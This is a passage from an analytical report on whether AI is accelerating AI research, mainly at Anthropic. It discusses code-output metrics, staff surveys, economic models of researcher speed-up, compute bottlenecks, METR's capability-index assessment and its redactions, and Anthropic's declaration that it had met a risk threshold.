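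AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa compared the pull requests of ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by that estimate reduces it to about 4.4 times, and the range gives 3.1 to 6.6. This correction is rough because the sample is small, the models have changed since, and Becker and colleagues' own estimate from the trial was lower.

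Jellyfish Research's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* also finds that going from no AI use to full use is associated with 18% more added lines per pull request. But longer pull requests can do more, so the increase doesn't measure wordiness directly.

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent increase in output. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. That last point is an impression, however, and people who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow longer.

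Some of the extra code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistical methods for a single check. GitHub commits suggest that code counts can grow much faster than value. Anthropic notes that developers and their tools made about a billion commits there in 2025 and were on pace for 14 billion a year by mid-2026, but few people would conclude that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

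Still, the eightfold rise is large enough to leave a gain after heavy discounting. Dividing by the highest estimate of wordiness leaves 3.1 times as much code as before. If half of that is code nobody would have written by hand, and that half is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the total is worth 1.7 times the old output. The gain would disappear only if the low-value share reached about three quarters. This assumes that the remaining code is as good as before, which many of Anthropic's staff believed by mid-2026, though they had rated Claude's code below human code in late 2025.

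The count is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's engineers produce more useful code, but it doesn't show how much more, or how much the extra code speeds up research.

The share of code that AI writes, which is more than 80% at Anthropic, is a much weaker measure of productivity. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman gave a similar figure for OpenAI in April 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. A company could reach that share without producing more if its engineers stopped writing code and spent the same time writing instructions for AI. The share is also hard to measure. If output is eight times the old level, the 20% not credited to Claude would be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to write. Anthropic acknowledges that this 20% includes some of Claude's lines that its records miss, as well as code generated by other programs.

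### Using a staff survey to rule out a risk

In a report on catastrophic risks, Anthropic also used the survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey could not support this conclusion.

The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who all chose it could have meant anywhere from 1% to 49%.

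METR also thought the survey encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read in the introduction that the results would help decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

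These flaws would make the model look less capable, whereas questions about productivity tend to make AI look more helpful, so a forecaster can't assume that all staff surveys err in the same direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely.

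### Better questions

For questions about risk, METR recommends letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also advises companies to use neutral wording, survey more people, and report how long each person had used the model.

On productivity, METR mainly advises defining the gain precisely and asking about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, because they may judge the gains more objectively than employees judge their own. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of productivity and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't typical. Such employees would give answers that are easier to interpret, but they might share the forecasters' assumptions.

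METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who predicted a value gain of 2.5 for March 2027 report that gain then. It also suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. That would give respondents a reason to name a realistic price, and researchers could see how much the people who lost access got done without AI.

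## How much of a coding speed-up reaches AI research

Anthropic's records show its staff merging eight times as many lines of code in mid-2026 as before 2025. Kwa uses increases in code output like this to estimate that researchers have sped up by a factor of about 2.8. Cotra works backward from the pace of AI progress and estimates a factor of 4 to 10.

### From code to research output

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. The value of the research is

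*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Here *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median guess of the people he asked, and assumes that AI gives no help with other work, so *N* stays the same. If the amount of code is multiplied by *M*, the researcher speed-up *U* is

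*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The overall speed-up depends a good deal on β, the share of researchers' time spent coding. It would be 1.87 if that share were 30% and 4.29 if it were 70%. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Economists often use time shares as weights, an approximation based on Hulten's theorem. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that this approximation assumes people do 1% more of a task when its cost falls by 1%. Researchers may respond more or less strongly, so Kwa also tries other assumptions.

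### Why substitution barely matters here

A more general formula allows for how easily code can replace other work:

*Y* = (β*C*^ρ + (1 − β)*N*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At σ = 0, researchers need both kinds in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the simpler one above. At higher values, extra code more easily makes up for a shortage of other work.

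Let *g* be how many times faster AI makes coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

*U* = (β*g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1)

For example, at σ = 2 the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1) ÷ 2. Putting that into the second equation with *M* = 8 gives *g* = 4.83 and *U* = 2.91.

The next table repeats this for other values of σ. Its last column shows what would follow if 8 were the increase in coding speed instead of the increase in code:

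| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher speed-up | Researcher speed-up if coding were 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers with faster tools spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest increase in speed is enough to produce that much code. These effects almost cancel out, so eight times as much code implies a similar research speed-up in either case. Kwa therefore prefers to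 start from the amount of code, because it already reflects how people have redistributed their time.

The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's code output rose to 30 times its old level, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give researcher speed-ups from 3.5 to 8.5.

The eightfold rise is also evidence about σ. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code they produced. Kwa finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. But this assumes that people use their time sensibly. Someone convinced that other work is a hard limit could instead conclude from the same rise that much of the code is useless.

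### Discounting the extra code

AI probably speeds up the writing of a throwaway script more than the writing of code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes, and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code.

Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. If they now produce eight times as many lines, low-stakes coding would have become 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. Low-stakes code would make up about three quarters of the lines but take only a quarter of the coding time. The total value of the code would be 6.2 times as high, and the researcher speed-up would be the square root of that, 2.49. Kwa thinks low-stakes code plausibly took between 30% and 90% of coding time originally, which gives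 a speed-up of 2.33 to 2.66.

Those figures don't correct for AI's wordier code. The rough correction reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold, and the researcher speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08. It removes 45% of the code but only about a fifth of the speed-up, because coding is half the job.

Kwa's best guess is a speed-up of about 2.5 times, and he thinks one below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold speed-up is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one measure. Rush points out that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5 times. The simple formula then gives a researcher speed-up of only 1.6 times.

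Rush also questions the figure because it is an average over everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, which sells coding tools as well as doing research. If most of the increase came from people building products, research gained less. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of their new code they use.

### From researchers to AI progress

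Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt combines the two as follows:

*R* = *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

*L* is the researcher speed-up and *K* is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases. *R* is the resulting speed-up in software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same chips. With no extra computing power, *K* is 1, so a researcher speed-up of 2.83 makes software progress 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the original pace of software progress would take a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

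Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, even if its researchers were already more than twice as fast. But Greenblatt's calculation has another step, which Kwa leaves out. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to growth in training compute, which faster researchers don't affect, so overall progress *P* accelerates by

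*P* = ⅔*R* + ⅓

Making researchers 2.83 times as fast then makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher speed-up of 5.3. Overall progress speeds up even less if AI accelerates only the engineering, which is one reason why *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold engineering speed-up raises overall progress by at most 20%.

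The exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's judgement, and he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. That range matters more than any of Kwa's adjustments for substitution. Doubling overall progress requires a researcher speed-up of 3.7x if the exponent is 0.7, and 21x if it is 0.3.

Anthropic gave an even higher estimate, saying that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. That would be about 40-fold if the observed gain was the fourfold figure from its staff survey. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate, which would require an exponent of about 0.25 in his formula. He thinks doubling progress would take about a fivefold gain, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to need about an eightfold one. These estimates are not comparable if the survey's fourfold figure measured something other than researchers' speed.

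### Working backward from faster progress

Cotra does the same calculation in reverse. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, software must improve 2.5 times as fast if it previously supplied two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if it supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She sets both exponents at 0.5 and squares that range to get a researcher speed-up of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 to allow for harder ideas.

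The next table converts different rates of overall progress, using Greenblatt's split between software and training compute and leaving out the effect of harder ideas:

| Overall progress due to AI | Software progress | Researcher speed-up, exponent 0.55 | Researcher speed-up, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
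| 3 times | 4 | 12 | 16 |

METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, and that uncertainty alone makes the answer range from 2 to 16. Working backward from the acceleration magnifies errors, while working forward from the code count shrinks them. If Kwa's code count is off by a factor of 2, his result changes by a factor of only 1.4.

Kwa and Cotra also measure different things. Kwa deliberately counts only help with coding, while Cotra's figure has to cover everything AI does for researchers. His code counts come from April to June 2026, and her estimate of progress runs to October, after several more months of better models. Kwa's target of 3.5 is for doubling software progress, while Cotra asks what it takes to double progress overall. Unlike Kwa, she also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

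These differences explain much of the gap. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which requires a researcher speed-up of about 4 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's figure rises to 3.2 if AI also helps a little with other work, and code output was still growing when he made the estimate. The two approaches are compatible, but they aren't independent evidence, because they use nearly the same formula and data from the same company.

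### The shortage of computing power

If a company's researchers already have more experiments ready than its chips can run, coding the next one sooner achieves little. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on progress, even with abundant AI labour. One said that a backlog of experiments already existed.

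Forethought estimated that, even after accounting for limits on computing power, full automation of AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The range is wide because little is known about how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity σ like Kwa's, but between researchers and computing power. If the two can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to its price. They therefore fitted

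log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

This version of the estimate used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. It gave a σ of 2.58, so a 10% rise in relative wages went with about 28% more computing power per employee. At that value, extra AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

But experiments take more computing as AI models grow, roughly ten times as much for a model ten times as large if everything else stays the same. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version, which counts how many experiments a company's research compute could run on models close in size to its best ones. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without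 more large experiments.

The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. If the input is computing, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace people, but if the input is large experiments, their spending grew even as experiments got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

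The data are too weak to show which of these explanations is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, where it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff numbers include people who don't do research. The data end in 2024, so they provide little evidence about how well AI agents can get around a shortage of chips.

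The choice matters most for forecasts of runaway progress. When σ is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a limit if the supply of computing power is fixed. If computing power starts with a weight of 45%, as in Greenblatt's formula, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 1.1 at σ = 0.1. Whitfill and Wu conclude that software alone could then produce runaway progress only if improvements became easier to find as software got better, which they consider fairly implausible.

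### Did Anthropic's researchers have more chips?

Davidson's argument against the strongest bottleneck views also applies to the lowest of these estimates. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 to 2 times as fast, software progress must be roughly 2 to 2.5 times as fast. Without extra computing power, that speed-up is impossible if σ is 0.1 and barely possible if σ is 0.5.

This reasoning depends on how much computing power the researchers had for experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But a company can train its main models on the usual schedule while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments.

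Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more chips as AI sped up its researchers, because each additional chip is more useful when researchers can test ideas faster. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's tentative 80%.

Extra chips would also bring Cotra's calculation much closer to Kwa's. In Greenblatt's formula, multiplying both labour and computing power by 2.5 makes software progress 2.5 times as fast, which is enough to double overall progress. The researcher speed-up needed falls from 5.3 to 2.5, slightly less than Kwa's 2.83. An outsider can't tell from the pace of progress alone whether it came from a large researcher speed-up or from a smaller one with more chips.

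OpenAI's data have the same problem. The Rundown AI reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the supply of computing power had also grown. The record may show only that AI agents helped people use the extra chips.

Computing power may not stay scarce enough to stop the acceleration. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which alone would multiply research effort by 1.6 each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as fast, total research effort would grow 5.1-fold. Some of that increase would only offset ideas getting harder to find. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one could still appear later.

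### Choosing what to test

Good research judgement gets more improvements from limited computing power. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month, and 10 of them lead to improvements. Faster coding gets the next 100 ready sooner, but the company can still run only 100 a month. If AI chose the experiments better, 20 might lead to improvements. Better judgement about small experiments could help even more. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can reliably predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many.

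There is little evidence so far that AI supplies this judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs, chance alone could move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best model was only marginally distinguishable from guessing.

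Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. The sample is too small to show that judgement got worse, but judgement did not visibly improve even though the models improved rapidly at coding over the same months.

*TASTE* is still limited evidence about the research that makes AI more capable. Safety proposals often have no quick, measurable result, while researchers can test whether a new training method is faster. The experts' labels are also opinions, and the estimated human score of 77% suggests that experts often disagree. Anthropic compared its models with researchers who had taken a wrong turn and found improvement from one model to the next, though Claude did the grading.

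Lifland and colleagues infer much better AI research judgement from the pace of progress. In their simulated futures that match METR's estimate, AI's research judgement in September 2026 typically equals that of a median researcher. They fitted a model to the acceleration and did not test judgement directly, so their result would be too high if something else caused the acceleration. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April that its gains were concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

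Fast progress is compatible with poor scores on *TASTE* if companies gain mainly from work whose results can be checked, where agents can make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. However, this takes computing power, and a lot of it when each idea needs a large training run.

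## Is AI development itself going faster?

Estimating AI progress from coding speed means guessing how much research depends on code, chips and judgement. A company can avoid those guesses by comparing how quickly its models improve now with how quickly they improved before. METR did this at Anthropic and published the results on November 5, 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed forecasts for a future model and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

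METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance to. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

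### How the capability index works

The main public evidence is a capability index, which places many benchmarks and models on one scale. A single benchmark can't track progress for long because, according to Epoch AI, the best models tend to get nearly everything right within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has built its own version, called AECI.

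Both use item response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who have taken different exams. In its usual form, it assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, and a model scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. The model's capability is then 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second is 3 units harder. If a later model scores 73% on the second, its capability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above the earlier model's capability, even if it was never tested on the first.

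According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the two sets of benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Twice the old rate, with wide margins

METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

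| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to build the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what the index can show.

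METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including them would make the comparison less informative. The public data don't show which explanation is right.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most team members thought the rate had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

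### Problems with the scale

The formula makes the index sensitive to small errors when models score near 100%. With *a* equal to 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of capability, while raising it from 97% to 98% adds 0.42. A few wrongly marked answers can therefore change the index ten times as much near the top of the scale as in the middle. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this is a practical problem for the newest models.

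Lewis's objection that AI capability has no natural scale applies here too. Multiplying every score by ten would leave METR's ratio at 1.9, but stretching only the upper part of the scale would raise it. The acceleration may still be real, but the lack of a natural scale explains why reasonable assumptions give such different answers.

Growth in the index has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that the gain may be smaller on tasks that are harder to verify.

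METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the growth from reasoning models. This makes a second near-doubling harder to attribute to those models. But another change in training could have had a similar effect in 2025 or 2026, and outsiders know too little about Anthropic's methods to rule it out.

### A jump or a lasting change

The case for acceleration is weaker with public models alone. Mowshowitz concedes that someone could argue from them that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic gave with a recent Haiku model.

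A commenter on the forum LessWrong tested this further by having Claude redraw METR's chart. In dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. A one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points quite well. The difference matters for anyone extending the trend:

| Explanation | Old rate | Rate if the trend continues |
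|---|---|---|
| One jump, then back to the old trend | 15 points a year | 15 points a year |
| A jump, then growth 1.63 times as fast | 15 points a year | About 25 points a year |
| Steady growth at 1.9 times the old rate | 15 points a year | About 29 points a year |

METR found that the newest internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. However, these models are not all independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and suspects that each pair came from the same initial training. The scores within each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

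METR's time horizons for public models don't show a clear change of pace during 2026 either. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found about the same tenfold annual growth as an earlier analysis. This is only modest evidence against METR's estimate, because Anthropic keeps some of its strongest models private.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4 and an AI share of 50%, the factor would be only 1.2.

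The 80% is a subjective judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits the timing, since the acceleration began before Anthropic had its Mythos models. By October 2026, METR thinks, AI had become the main cause.

Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. The reported 12-fold speed-up came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

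Most of the benefit METR could describe came from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers reported "signs of life", early results that made them think such contributions might come soon.

A comparison with the past can also understate AI's contribution. If new ideas had become harder to find, progress without AI might have dropped to three quarters of its old rate. AI would then have had to make progress a third faster just to match the old rate. AI could therefore be responsible for more than 80% of the observed speed-up, although its share could also be smaller if hiring or extra chips for experiments contributed.

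### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed what it had to leave out and could still state its main conclusions. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

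Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote, in a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

Readers therefore have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the question that matters most for forecasts. METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, when it rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticizes redactions.

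### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic had published a less dramatic assessment, saying that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also had a model called Model 2, which seemed stronger than Mythos, and did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

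The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

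In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the choice of method can move an estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. The episode is some evidence against the common suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its progress to impress investors, because its public wording made the acceleration sound smaller than its private analysis did. However, the company may have had another reason for caution, since crossing the threshold brings new obligations.

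### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The threshold requires AI progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also contribute enough to the speedup that the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration.

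The condition about automation is easy to meet, because an AI share somewhat below half could still count as substantial, and METR's 80% is well above that. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

The observed pace of progress may have doubled, but this is a closer call, and the public data can't establish it. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, though its range extends well above 2. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the baseline too low, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier progress.

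Anthropic can declare the threshold met without showing that a doubling has already happened, because its policy also counts progress that the company expects. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met under its policy, based on what it expected from future models rather than on a measured doubling.

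Anthropic's plan once this threshold is crossed includes ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development work, and regular checks of how its models behave. Its stricter recommendations for the whole industry call for developers to be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not steal their models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations on its own.

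### Different evidence at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

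This is the clearest evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up the progress of its models. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code, so the share of code can't explain why one company sees an acceleration and the other doesn't. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or its earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The two companies also use different indices, and neither has published enough for an outsider to apply the same method to both.

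Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). This need not contradict the October report. AI can contribute a lot while the overall rate stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed, and newer models may have helped more than those in the earlier data. But Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measured rate, so it is weaker evidence than the October figures.

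OpenAI's data describe its research process rather than how fast its models improve overall. The record number of experiments per experimenter in August and Naam's finding of slow growth in the internal time horizon of OpenAI's agents both fit a modest acceleration about as well as a large one. OpenAI's top threshold, five times the 2024 pace, is far above even METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### Measurements that outsiders could check

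Better public data could narrow several of these disagreements:

| What companies could publish | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Training compute needed to reach a fixed score, every six months | Whether training methods are improving faster |
| Computing power available for experiments, per researcher | How much of the acceleration comes from extra chips |
| Index scores of internal models, with the date staff got access | Whether progress jumped once or changed pace |
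| Scores on the same open-ended research tasks, graded by outsiders | Whether the gains extend beyond tasks that a program can mark |
| Share of research work that people still direct, under one definition | How much AI does alone |

The first would be the most useful, because even a rough measurement could distinguish a normal year from one that reaches the threshold. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's ninefold gain comes from three times as much training compute and methods that are three times as efficient. If compute still grows threefold, methods have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the threshold's 81-fold gain. The compute needed to reach a fixed score would then fall to one twenty-seventh in a year, instead of one third.

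A fall in training costs would not show that AI had sped up research, because a human discovery could also make training cheaper. To test whether AI was the cause, a company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams several weeks before the others, then compare how many useful improvements each group found. This would be closer to a proper experiment than asking people how fast they feel. However, research takes months to produce results, and a company competing with others may not want to withhold its best tool from some of its teams.

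Some evidence is available without the companies' help, but it is hard to interpret. In an analysis METR published in August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI had sped them up. These records don't depend on a company's choice of benchmarks, but they cover only part of what AI researchers do. Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks either, and Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year throughout, becoming a larger part of the total.

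Companies have a commercial reason to hide the most useful figures, since a rival could learn from them how far behind it is. They could publish after a delay, but Brinsa points out that oversight would matter most in the months between an internal advance and its disclosure. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. This could give lawmakers the full evidence while it is still current, though the public would still have to rely on someone else's interpretation of it.

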